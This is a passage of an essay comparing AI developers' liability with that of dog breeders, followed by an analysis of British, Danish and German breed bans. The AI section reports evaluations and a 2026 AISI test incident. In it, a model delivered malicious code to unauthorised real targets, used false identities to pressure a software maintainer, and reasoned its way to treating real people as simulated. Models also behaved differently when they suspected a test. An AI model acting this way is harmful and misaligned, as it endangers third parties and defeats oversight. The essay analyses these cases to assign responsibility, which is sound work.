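Weinstock prefers dogs as a model because societies have long experience deciding who pays when something nonhuman causes harm. The framework also allows different rules for different agents. A bank's website, for example, could turn away any agent that lacks the equivalent of a collar identifying its owner.

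The survey evidence on dogs doesn't support the pit bull's bad reputation, but Weinstock only needs the name as a label. A bigger problem is that his framework leaves out the breeder. Unlike a wolf, even an ownerless agent has something like a breeder, because some company trained the model inside it. If thousands of layers of agents separate an agent from whoever first set it running, as Weinstock fears, the developer may be the only responsible party a victim can still find.

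*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) also overlooks the developer. It proposes adapting England's Animals Act so that a user who releases an AI agent "into the wild" is strictly liable for the harm it does, as the keeper of a dangerous animal would be. Victims would not have to prove what the user intended, but the user would have to pay for harm caused by a disposition they didn't create and may not have been able to detect.

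### Employees, products and negligence

Other writers compare an AI agent with an employee. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Lior argued in 2019 that this rule becomes appropriate as models grow more autonomous, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also says the law of agency can help decide when someone should be liable, and suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

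An AI agent resembles an employee in some ways that a dog doesn't, since it takes detailed instructions and does skilled work for someone else's benefit. But an employer is usually liable only if the employee did something wrongful, so a court would have to decide what counts as carelessness in a model. *Governing AI Agents* describes one option, which is to hold agents built for a specific field to a higher standard. It notes that large developers might then avoid building specialised agents, leaving that work to companies with fewer resources and less reliable products.

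Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio prefer to treat robots as manufactured products that are somewhat unpredictable. In their view, an animal's owner can only train a creature that already exists, whereas a manufacturer creates the robot. Product liability therefore falls directly on the developer, which is an advantage if the developer is the one who can fix the fault. It is less clear what counts as a defect in a product that can write poetry, give medical advice and operate a computer.

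In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Negligence makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He thinks it suits these models because it is flexible enough for their many uses, while product liability may not cover, for instance, models that a developer uses only internally. Negligence also takes more account of benefits to other people. If a free medical chatbot saved many lives but occasionally gave harmful advice, a developer that had to pay for every injury but received nothing for the lives saved might withdraw it, even though it did far more good than harm.

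His defence is qualified, because he thinks courts would need to change the law of negligence. He thinks they should let victims claim for some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. They should also adopt a "malfunction doctrine", which would let a victim take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong if the model does something closely analogous to a crime or is clearly less safe than people could legitimately expect.

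Of these approaches, negligence allows the most use of the comparison with breeders. It requires a court to decide what a careful person in the developer's position would have done, and what we know about careful breeders can help answer that.

### The breeder argument, premise by premise

Applied to developers, the argument goes like this:

1. If you choose which dispositions to reproduce, and could have observed that one of them is dangerous, you are responsible for reproducing it even if you don't know what causes it.
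2. Developers choose which dispositions to reproduce.
3. Developers can observe dangerous dispositions in their models before those models do serious harm.
4. Developers can do something about the dispositions they observe.

Therefore, developers are responsible for the dangerous dispositions that they observed, or could have observed, and reproduced anyway.

Premise 1 is the most secure, because ignorance of what makes a dog attack excuses neither its keeper nor its breeder. Johnson and Verdicchio seem to give more weight to knowledge of the mechanism. They reject the comparison with animals partly because, they say, people completely understand a robot's circuits and wrote its software. That doesn't describe a language model well, since nobody wrote its habits. Danaher also replies that scientists have mapped the genes and nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* without becoming responsible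 for what the worms do. So understanding a mechanism isn't enough to make someone responsible, and the breeder's case shows it isn't necessary either.

Premise 2 is weak when an unwanted trait first appears, but much stronger if the developer notices the trait and trains the next model in the same way. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that an owner only trains an existing animal, but a breeder influences what kind of animal will exist. Danaher similarly says that domesticated animals aren't simply natural, because people have selected them for many generations. Still, "choose" is too strong a word for a trait that arises as a side effect of a reward, such as the goblins, which nobody at OpenAI chose.

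Premise 3 is the most doubtful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for and against it. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave eight models cybersecurity tasks in 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had a permitted target, and they recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did so.

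So a test that harms nobody can reveal a dangerous disposition, and a developer could run one like it before releasing a model. But AISI built this test only after Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, when it was much easier to know what to look for.

A clean result can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but when GPT-5.5 didn't go through with an attack, its written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's was mostly about the attack being harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse if attacking were easier, much as a dog behind a high fence might bite if the fence were lowered.

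Models may also recognise a test. A dog doesn't work out what a temperament test is for, though it may behave better in front of a stranger. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended and respects limits) in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models suspected this much more often and attacked much less. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the drop in attacks, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they suspected a test.

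Developers also can't just ask a model what it would do. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the real attack, six of the seven models they compared often kept attacking in situations where they said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

Premise 3 is therefore true of only some dispositions, though it becomes true of more as tests improve. A developer with a large budget and full access to its models can observe far more than an outsider can.

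Premise 4 is easier to defend than it looks. Retraining may fail to remove a bad trait, and penalties may teach the model to hide it, but the developer can still decide not to release the model, just as a breeder who can't cure a dog's bad temper can decide not to breed from it.

Developers may even have more freedom to act than breeders. Danaher describes how the neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. We don't expect farmers to control their bulls this way, mainly, Danaher thinks, because it would be cruel. If models have no welfare to protect, that reason doesn't apply to them, and we can expect developers to intervene wherever it helps. That expectation might change if some models turn out to have moral status.

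### Screening, disclosure and withdrawal

If the argument works, a developer should screen each model for dangerous dispositions before release. How much testing is reasonable depends partly on how many people will use the model. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs £500,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cost each user an average of 10p. For a company with a million users, the expected saving is

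0.1 × 1,000,000 × £0.10 = £10,000

which is far less than the test costs. For a developer whose model reaches 100 million users through many such companies, it is £1 million, or twice the cost. The same test can be a waste of money for every deployer and a bargain for the developer.

A developer should also disclose the dangerous tendencies it knows about, as an honest breeder would tell a buyer that both of a puppy's parents bite. A useful warning includes the circumstances in which the behavior occurs. A deployer could do much more with a warning that the model is likely to exceed its permissions if it gets stuck on a difficult task than with a warning that it "may behave unexpectedly."

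A breeder has a duty to stop using a bad line. The equivalent duty for an AI developer is less obvious, because a developer can pass on a trait in several ways. It may build the next model from the same weights, reuse the reward that produced the trait, or train on text that the old model wrote. OpenAI suspects that the last of these helped the goblin habit spread. A developer that finds a dangerous trait should check all three before training a successor.

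Finally, a developer should withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. This is easy if the model runs on the developer's own computers. OpenAI took about a day to undo the flattering version of GPT-4o. But if people have already downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall every copy, just as a breeder cannot recall every puppy and its descendants. A developer should therefore screen a model more thoroughly before publishing its weights than before offering it as a service that can be switched off.

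Liability can discourage developers from fulfilling these duties. If developers were strictly liable only for characteristics they knew about, as dog keepers are in England, they would have a reason not to look too closely. Negligence is better in this respect, since failing to look can itself be careless, but a test report that reveals a problem is still useful evidence for anyone who sues. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of such claims will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies heavily on them to do so. His malfunction doctrine would help, because a developer couldn't defeat a claim just by having no records. He doesn't think any change to liability law would be enough, and wants government institutions or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly.

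### Why not leave it to the keeper?

However, animal law places most liability on the keeper, and a dog's keeper looks more like a model's deployer than its developer. Anyone who adopts the analogy as Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu did should conclude that deployers and users ought to pay for most of the harm, and developers for little of it.

The keeper pays for the harm a dog does because he controls the dog and knows it best, while the breeder has sold it. Deployers have similar control over a model, since they decide what instructions it receives and whether it can send emails or spend money. A deployer that lets an untested agent make payments from customers' accounts shouldn't be able to make the developer pay for all the resulting losses.

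The rest of the comparison fits badly. Many deployers never possess the model. They send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers, so the developer is more like someone who hires out a dog by the hour than someone who has sold it. The developer can also change the model after the deployer has chosen it, which a breeder can't do to a dog they have sold. In April 2025, for example, an update to GPT-4o changed how the model behaved for people who were already using it.

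Deployers are also badly placed to discover rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million conversations. A deployer with 10,000 conversations a year has about a 1% chance of seeing it that year. A developer whose model has a billion conversations a year could find about a thousand cases, if it has the right to look and the tools to find them. A dog's keeper sees more of its behaviour than anyone else does, but with a model that is usually the developer, who also holds the results of its own tests.

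*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* also concludes that developers should bear more of the liability. It cites findings that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, or as the gap between what the developer and the operator know grows. Buiten, a legal scholar cited in *Governing AI Agents*, takes the more moderate view that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control.

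The case for holding developers responsible is stronger because AI models are copied. A single missed fault may reach millions of users at once, and only the developer can then remove it from every copy.

It seems right for developers and deployers to share responsibility according to what each could have found out and changed. A deployer should answer for the permissions it gave the model and for ignoring warnings. A developer should answer for dispositions that reasonable screening would have revealed, and for warnings it failed to give. When a model's weights are published, whoever runs it bears more of the responsibility, especially if they have retrained it, because the developer has lost control of it.

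### The attack during AISI's July 2026 test

In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well seven models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had to solve security challenges on simulated networks, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its staff deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to see what the models were capable of. In 10 of the 122 runs, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

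In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means. It then submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer spotted the code and rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

AISI was in the keeper's position because it had charge of the model and decided what the model could reach. It was also testing for dangerous abilities, and someone who tests whether a dog bites shouldn't do it off the lead in a public park. AISI acknowledges in its report that its staff had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and didn't reconsider it soon enough. They had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened, so they didn't discover the behaviour, which began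 on 25 July, until a general security alert on 28 July. They then stopped every run within an hour.

Some of the tasks were also faulty, because the instructions prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. The faulty tasks don't fully explain the incident, since models also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

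So AISI owed the public a closed test environment, or at least live monitoring, whatever it believed about the model's character. AISI (2026) now accepts this, writing that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Its failure resembles that of Francis Hodder, who left his pack of terriers behind an entrance with no gate.

Could AISI have prevented the attack just by telling the model to leave real people alone? Järviniemi and colleagues tested something close to this by replaying the incident in a simulation. A model on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far, and they edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. When they also added a section telling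 it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. A clear prohibition would therefore probably have helped a great deal, but not reliably. (An instruction at the start of the task might have worked better than one in a summary.)

The replays also suggest why the evidence had so little effect. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In one case it took a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. But they had no access to Anthropic's training data, and describe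 their evidence for this cause as indirect.

Anthropic may have had a duty to say more about the disposition, even though it had already described it in documents about earlier models. AISI's report says it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against this kind of behaviour. If so, the earlier descriptions hadn't conveyed the practical danger, at least to the people who most needed to know.

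Anthropic might also have found clearer evidence sooner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, narrowed them to 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further case as serious. A similar search in the spring would have let Anthropic warn testers months before AISI's exercise. The models in those four cases were connected to the internet through a misconfiguration, which partly excuses the company for not looking. Still, a developer with so many records and such good tools has less excuse than a breeder who would have to telephone every former buyer.

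The victim of an attack like this would also find causation easier to prove against a developer than against a dog breeder. In the simulated tests, (60 − 8)/60, or about 87%, of Mythos 5's attacks were in excess of the older Opus 4.8's rate, well above the half that a court would normally require. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the figure is (60 − 32)/60, or about 47%, which falls just short. Neither comparison is perfect, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of room before finishing, which may have lowered its score, and GPT-6 Astra's output in 89% of runs described the results it was given as fabricated. The right comparison in a negligence case would be with the model that Anthropic would have produced with reasonable care, and nobody has measured that model's attack rate.

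Anthropic's best defence is that AISI had removed the safeguards and opened the internet connection, and that Anthropic's public models don't run under those conditions. This is a good reason to hold AISI mainly responsible for the attack on the maintainer. But the safeguards only masked the disposition, which came from Anthropic's training. Every copy of Mythos 5 had it, and no change to AISI's test environment could remove it.

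## What do breed laws forbid, and how do they decide which dogs are covered?

Breed-specific laws are meant to prevent injuries, whereas liability law applies after a dog has hurt someone. Lawmakers have to choose which dogs to list, and the police need a way to tell whether a particular dog belongs to a listed type.

### Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act

In May 1991 a pit bull terrier mauled six-year-old Rukhsana Khan in a Bradford park. Newspapers demanded action, and on 10 June the home secretary, Kenneth Baker, introduced a bill that went through all its Commons stages in one sitting (Walliss, Allen and Flynn, *The XL Bully Ban*, 2026).

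Section 1 of the resulting Act names two types, the pit bull terrier and the Japanese tosa. It also lets a minister add any type that appears to be bred for fighting or to have the characteristics of such a type. Baker used this power in July to add the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Brasileiro, through the *Dangerous Dogs (Designated Types) Order 1991*. Britain had an estimated 10,000 pit bulls, only one known tosa and no known dogs of the two added types, so in practice the Act was about pit bulls.

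For dogs of a listed type, the UK Parliament made it an offence to:

- breed from them, or sell, exchange, give away or advertise them
- have them in a public place without a muzzle and a lead
- abandon them or let them stray
- possess them at all after a set date, unless they are exempt.

The maximum penalty is six months in prison, a fine, or both. A typical case goes like this:

1. A police or council officer seizes a dog in a public place because it appears to be of a listed type. To take a dog from someone's home on these grounds, the police need a warrant.
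2. A specially trained Dog Legislation Officer examines the dog and writes a report.
3. If the case goes to court, the court presumes that the dog is of the listed type unless the keeper shows otherwise. A keeper who wants to dispute it must give the prosecution at least 14 days' notice of the evidence, and will need an expert. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the keeper knew what type of dog it was, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Dangerous Dog Offences*.
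4. After a conviction, the court must order the dog's destruction unless it is satisfied that the dog is not a danger to the public.

The presumption in step 3 matters most for borderline dogs. If two experts disagree and the court can't decide between them, the keeper loses, whereas in most criminal trials the prosecution would lose.

The dog's temperament matters only in step 4. Good behaviour can't make an unexempted dog legal, but it can save the dog from being destroyed. The 1991 Act at first made destruction mandatory, although courts were reluctant to have a friendly dog put down because of its looks. Since 1997 they have been able to spare such a dog if its keeper is a "fit and proper person" and complies with conditions.

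### The XL Bully and the exemption scheme

The XL Bully is the largest variety of the American Bully, a heavily muscled type of dog that was not on the 1991 list. After several deaths, including that of ten-year-old Jack Lis in November 2021, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a ban in September 2023. In England and Wales, the rules on breeding, selling, muzzles and leads took effect on 31 December 2023. Since 1 February 2024, it has been illegal to keep an XL Bully there without a certificate of exemption. Scotland and Northern Ireland introduced similar rules later in 2024.

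The government received 61,000 applications for exemption before the deadline, according to the BBC's *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs?* Owners had to pay £92.40 for each dog and have it neutered and microchipped. They must keep the dog securely at home, and it must be muzzled and on a lead in public. Anyone who missed the deadline can now get an exemption only through a court, after the police have seized the dog.

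Police in England and Wales seized 4,586 suspected banned dogs from February to September 2024. That is about 570 a month, compared with about 24 a month in 2023. These figures cover every listed type, although the headline of Jacques's *More than 4,500 XL Bully dogs seized by police since ban* (2025) attributes them all to XL Bullies. The police chief responsible for dangerous dogs asked for a way to settle some cases out of court, such as those of people who had bought a puppy without knowing that it was an XL Bully.

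Keepers of exempted dogs also used to need insurance against injuries to other people. The UK's governments dropped this condition from 1 July 2026 because, according to the Scottish Parliament (2026), the only UK provider was about to stop offering the insurance. Existing policies remain valid until they expire. The keeper's legal liability for a bite hasn't changed, but a victim may now win a claim against someone who has no insurance and can't afford to pay.

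From 1 November 2026, a second change bars keepers from leaving a child under 12 with a banned type of dog without adult supervision, according to PDSA's *Banned dog breeds* (2026). This rule concerns the home, where exempted dogs don't have to wear a muzzle.

### How officials recognise a banned type

A listed "type" is wider than a breed. In 1993 the High Court held that section 1 applies to any dog with a substantial number of the banned breed's physical characteristics. For pit bulls, courts can use the American Dog Breeders' Association's breed standard. For XL Bullies, Defra, the environment department, published its own standard, *Applying the XL Bully breed type conformation standard* (2023).

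The standard describes a large, powerfully built dog with a blocky head. An adult male must be at least 51 cm tall at the withers, the highest point of the back just behind the neck, and an adult female at least 48 cm. The other features include a broad, deep chest, prominent cheek muscles, a smooth coat and a low-set tail. None of them concerns behaviour. Defra doesn't specify how many features make a "substantial number", and it warns owners that the dog's breed name and any DNA results are irrelevant.

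A dog below the minimum height doesn't count as an XL Bully, according to Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council's *Dangerous and banned dogs*. The minimum is lower for females, so a 49 cm female can be illegal while her 50 cm brother is legal, even if he is heavier and worse-tempered.

An experiment called MuttMix, part of Morrill and colleagues' research, showed that looks are a poor guide to ancestry. In 2017, visitors to its website saw photographs, video and a short description of each of about thirty very mixed dogs, and tried to pick the three breeds that had contributed most to each one. The researchers had sequenced the dogs' DNA, so they knew the answers.

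Visitors found this very difficult. Hekman describes six of the dogs that each had about 25% American pit bull terrier ancestry, which is what a dog inherits from one grandparent on average. The six looked very different, and the share of visitors who guessed "pit bull" depended on a dog's looks rather than its ancestry. Features such as coat length, ear shape and beards often misled people.

MuttMix shows that an appearance test would pick out a different set of dogs from a test of pit bull ancestry. The law could therefore cover only one of two dogs with the same amount of pit bull ancestry. MuttMix doesn't show that British officials apply the law wrongly, because its visitors were members of the public, not trained officers, and ancestry is not part of the legal test.

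If a law restricts these dogs because of a temperament inherited from fighting dogs, appearance is a bad test, especially for mixed breeds. A mongrel can inherit a pit bull's head without the genes that affected its pit bull ancestor's temperament, or the reverse. Even ancestry would be a weak test, because breed predicts little about a dog's temperament.

Rebecca Brown argues on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog that if powerful dogs do more damage when they bite, it is reasonable to use a dog's build to decide whether to restrict it, and a genetic test would add little. She is replying to animal charities and vets who complain that the law judges dogs by their looks. She also doubts that these critics would like the law any better if it used DNA. That seems right about at least two of them, since the veterinary associations BVA and BSAVA (2021) want Parliament to repeal section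 1 and want dogs judged by "deed-not-breed".

Brown's argument supports a law based on build, which would cover every dog above a certain size or strength. She isn't defending breed-specific laws as a whole, and Britain's law differs from the one her argument supports. The XL Bully standard includes a glossy coat and well-opened nostrils, which don't make a bite worse. Many powerful dogs are also missing from the banned list, including the bull mastiff, the breed of the dog in *Curtis v Betts*, which is still legal.

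According to *Who Let the Dangerous Dogs Out?* (Haupt, 2006), the German states of Brandenburg and North Rhine-Westphalia extended their dog rules to all dogs at least 40 cm tall and over 20 kg. Officials can check height and weight with a tape measure and scales. But such a rule also covers most Labradors, so it could hardly be a ban. It would have to impose duties that the owners of millions of ordinary pets could reasonably accept, such as using a lead in crowded places.

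### Did the pit bull ban lead to the XL Bully?

If pit bulls are banned, someone who wants a powerful-looking dog may buy the most similar legal type instead. Breeders can also adapt to a ban based on appearance, because appearance is what they can most easily alter.

The order of events fits this explanation. Parliament banned pit bulls in 1991, and thirty-two years later the government had to add a large, muscular type that the original list did not cover. By then there were many more XL Bullies than there had been pit bulls in 1991. Owners submitted 61,000 applications for exemption, about six times the 1991 estimate of 10,000 pit bulls. Some applications were probably for other dogs, because Defra had advised owners to take precautions if they were unsure of their dog's type.

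But this doesn't establish how much the 1991 ban contributed, because fashions in dogs also change without bans. In the 1970s the British public worried mainly about German shepherds and Rottweilers. In the 1980s pit bulls became popular and people worried about them instead, although no law had banned the earlier breeds. *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites* (Nilson, Damsager and colleagues, 2018) cites research that similarly found that the breeds most over-represented in bite figures change with trends in ownership.

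Researchers could separate the effect of the ban from that of fashion by comparing how quickly XL Bullies spread where pit bulls were legal and where they weren't. They could also ask XL Bully owners whether they would have preferred a pit bull. Without such evidence, we can conclude only that the 1991 list didn't prevent another powerful type from becoming common, and may have encouraged it.

The same could happen with the XL Bully ban. Defra distinguishes the XL Bully from smaller American Bullies, known as Micro, Pocket, Standard and Classic. A breeder could stay outside the XL Bully standard by producing males just under 51 cm, though a court might still class some of these dogs as pit bulls.

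### Why German shepherds are usually missing

Baker's choice of dogs for the 1991 Act depended partly on who owned them. In his autobiography, which Walliss and colleagues quote, he acknowledges that "Alsatians and other domestic breeds" (Alsatians are German shepherds) caused the most reported bites. But he expected an outcry from what he called the "green welly" brigade, the Conservative Party's rural supporters, if he put their dogs in the same category as pit bulls. It also helped him that the pit bull owners who appeared on television usually had tattoos and dogs with names like Killer.

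In June 2010 Denmark banned the breeding, import and new ownership of thirteen breeds, a list that also left out German shepherds. It ordered owners to have existing pit bull terriers and tosas put down. Owners of the other eleven breeds, which included the American Staffordshire terrier, the American bulldog and the Kangal, could keep their dogs if they muzzled and leashed them in public. Nilson and colleagues point out that earlier research had identified German shepherds as a high-risk breed, and question how the Danish legislators chose the breeds.

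A breed list can fairly leave out a breed that bites many people, because a common breed may cause more bites in total even if each dog is less likely to bite. German critics of breed lists, quoted by Haupt, claimed that even if a bull terrier were ten times as likely to bite as a German shepherd, people would still be fifty times as likely to be bitten by a German shepherd or one of its crosses. Both figures can be true only if there are 500 German shepherds and crosses for every bull terrier.

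On those figures, banning bull terriers would restrict the individually riskier dogs but prevent at most one in 51 of these bites. Banning German shepherds would prevent up to 50 of the 51, but it would restrict 500 times as many dogs, each a tenth as likely to bite. A legislature will look at the rate per dog if it wants to be fair to individual keepers, or at the total number of bites if it wants to prevent as many as possible. Neither aim justifies leaving out a breed because its owners are respectable or politically important.

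Lists made from similar evidence can also differ widely. In June 2000, two dogs of mixed bull terrier and pit bull ancestry killed a child playing in a Hamburg schoolyard. Within weeks, 14 of Germany's 16 states had passed or changed rules on dangerous dogs. The states that used breed lists named between four and 42 breeds. None listed the German shepherd, although the country had at least 500,000 of them.

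### What the German Constitutional Court decided

The German states' rules soon reached the courts. The Federal Administrative Court held that a dog's breed alone doesn't show that it is dangerous, so state authorities couldn't use their ordinary police powers to restrict dogs on that basis. They could act on a suspected danger only if a parliament had passed a specific law allowing it.

The federal parliament had passed its own law in 2001. It banned imports of pit bull terriers, American Staffordshire terriers, Staffordshire bull terriers and bull terriers, and restricted breeding. Breeders and other dog owners challenged the law before the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, BVerfG), which ruled on 16 March 2004 in *1 BvR 1778/01* (BVerfG, 2004).

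The court upheld the import ban on the four breeds. It accepted that a dog's breed alone is not enough to conclude that it is dangerous, since this also depends on its upbringing, the situation and above all the keeper. But it held that parliament may act if there are enough signs that dogs of certain breeds can become especially dangerous, even if only in combination with those other factors. Because human life was at stake, the court would overturn parliament's assessment of the danger only if that assessment was too mistaken to reasonably support such a measure.

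The evidence met this lenient standard. In a survey of 93 cities covering 1991 to 1995, German shepherds had caused trouble much more often than pit bulls, which ranked fourth among the breeds. The court replied that these totals mean little without knowing how many dogs of each breed there were. In Brandenburg in 2000, the four listed breeds were involved in biting incidents eight times as often as other dogs, relative to their numbers, though the court admitted that those numbers were mostly estimates.

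The owners argued that officials could test each dog's temperament instead. The court answered that a test shows only how a dog behaves at one moment, and an expert had told it that drugs can hide a dog's aggression during a test. That is a fair objection to relying on a single test, but an imperfect test may still be better evidence than a dog's breed. Haupt reports that when German authorities tested dogs of the four breeds, they found no unusual aggression.

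The court struck down two other parts of the law because the federal parliament had exceeded its powers, not because the evidence was too weak. One was the Animal Welfare Act's ban on breeding for increased aggression. The other was a rule in the criminal code that set a penalty of up to two years in prison for breaking a state's ban on breeding or trading in dangerous dogs. The states' bans differed too much to justify a single federal penalty.

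The BVerfG upheld the import ban on the condition that the federal parliament keep track of how often the listed breeds bite and what makes dogs aggressive, and change the law if its assumptions proved wrong. If other breeds turned out to bite about as often relative to their numbers, parliament would have to repeal the ban or extend it to them. Section 1 of Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act contains no such duty.

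This duty is hard to carry out. According to the court, neither the federal government nor the states seemed to keep reliable statistics on dog bites, and nobody had exact figures for the number of dogs of each breed. Parliament would first have to arrange for someone to collect this data.

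## Have breed bans reduced injuries, and have other rules done better?

Most researchers who have studied breed bans found no clear fall in dog bites afterwards. But some had too little data to detect the effect of even a successful ban, and most counted all bites together, although supporters of bans worry mainly about the rare severe ones. Experts tend to prefer rules that apply to every owner. There is some evidence that these rules work, though much of it is no better than the evidence on bans.

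### Odense before and after the Danish ban

When Denmark banned thirteen breeds in June 2010, it let most of the existing dogs live but required owners to muzzle and leash them in public. Nilson and colleagues looked for an effect in the records of Odense University Hospital, which has the only emergency department in a city of 188,000 people. Hospital staff recorded whether each bite happened in a private or a public place, but not the dog's breed.

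The records cover eight and a half years before the law, with 1,748 bites, and five years after it, with 874. The table shows the average number of bites per half-year. The last column gives the law's estimated effect after Nilson and colleagues allowed for trends, along with the 95% interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data).

| Place | Before | After | Simple change | Estimated effect of the law |
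|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 74.7 | 61.0 | −18% | −7.5% (−49% to +56%) |
| Public | 28.2 | 26.4 | −6% | +22% (−36% to +105%) |
| All | 102.8 | 87.4 | −15% | not estimated |

In the simple comparison, bites fell by 15%, which is more than chance would easily explain. But most of the drop was in private places, which is not where the ban should have worked first. The muzzles and leads should have reduced bites in public straight away, while bites at home should have declined only slowly, as the banned dogs died out.

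A long-term decline could explain the whole 15% drop. The midpoints of the two periods are nearly seven years apart, so a fall in bites of about 2.4% a year for other reasons would be enough. To account for this, Nilson and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the years before the law, projected it forward, and compared the projection with what happened. They found no statistically significant difference in either kind of place.

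They conclude that the law seems to have had no effect, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether it did. In private places, the data are compatible with the law having almost halved the number of bites or having increased it by half.

Odense was too small for the study to detect a modest fall in bites. If the thirteen breeds had caused 10% of the city's bites, removing all those dogs and replacing none would have reduced bites by only 10%. Nilson and colleagues calculate that detecting a fall of that size would take at least 20 years of data. They also had no comparison city without a ban, and many of the muzzled dogs were probably still alive when the data ended.

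The study is more informative about where bites happen. About 72% were in private places, where rules requiring muzzles in public don't apply.

### Missouri towns with and without breed laws

Researchers can also compare places instead of periods. More than 70 towns and cities in Missouri restrict or ban certain breeds. *Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities* (Wyker and Gupta, 2024) compared 48 postal areas that had such laws between 2010 and 2015 with 94 that didn't. Areas with breed laws had about 104 emergency visits for dog bites per 100,000 residents a year, and the others had about 99.

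Because the two sets of areas might differ in other ways that affect bites, Wyker and Gupta matched them on the share of boys aged 5 to 9 and 10 to 14 (the people dogs bite most often), the share of rented homes, and estimates of dog ownership. After this adjustment, the rate in areas with breed laws was 1.08 times the rate elsewhere. The margin of error they report implies a 95% interval of about 0.97 to 1.20. The lower end is a reduction of only 3%, so a large benefit is much harder to reconcile with this result than with the Danish one.

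The comparison still has a serious weakness, because a town may pass a breed law because its dogs bite a lot of people. Suppose a pit bull ban cut a town's rate from 120 visits per 100,000 residents to 104. The town would still look slightly worse than one that had a rate of 99 all along and no law. Matching on boys and rented homes can't correct for this. Correcting for it would require bite rates from before the laws, which Wyker and Gupta didn't have.

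The interval is also probably too narrow. Several postal areas can lie in one city and share one law, so the 48 areas aren't 48 separate tests. The "breed laws" ranged from outright bans to extra fees and warning signs, so a strict, well-enforced ban might do better than the average.

Both authors work for the ASPCA, an American animal charity that opposes breed-specific laws, but they explain their figures in enough detail for others to check. They go beyond those figures when they conclude that repealing breed bans seems to pose no greater risk to the public, because they didn't study any repeals.

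Their summary of earlier research is also one-sided. They cite studies from six countries and say that none found a reduction in serious injuries. Nilson and colleagues agree that most earlier studies found little evidence of an effect, but they also list two that reported one, by Raghavan and colleagues in the Canadian province of Manitoba and by Villalbí and colleagues in Catalonia. Both studies looked at hospital admissions, which usually involve worse injuries than visits to an emergency department. The Catalan researchers were cautious, and put the question "An effect of government regulation?" in their title. An Irish study of hospital admissions is among those that found little evidence of an effect.

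Nilson and colleagues warn that most of this research compares averages before and after a law, the method that gave the misleading 15% in Odense. This method can make a useless law look effective if bites were already falling, or hide a useful law's benefit if they were rising, so there is reason to be cautious about studies that found an effect as well as those that didn't.

### England and Wales since the XL Bully ban

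Britain's latest ban is harder to assess because bites were rising when it began. Britain seems to have no official national series of dog attacks recorded by the police, so journalists and researchers ask each force for its figures, and their totals don't agree. *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement* (Hogue, Howell and colleagues, 2026) gives 30,539 offences in 2023 in which a dog injured a person or an assistance dog. Countryfile's *Two years on* gives 31,398 for the same year and 32,568 for 2024, a rise of 4%.

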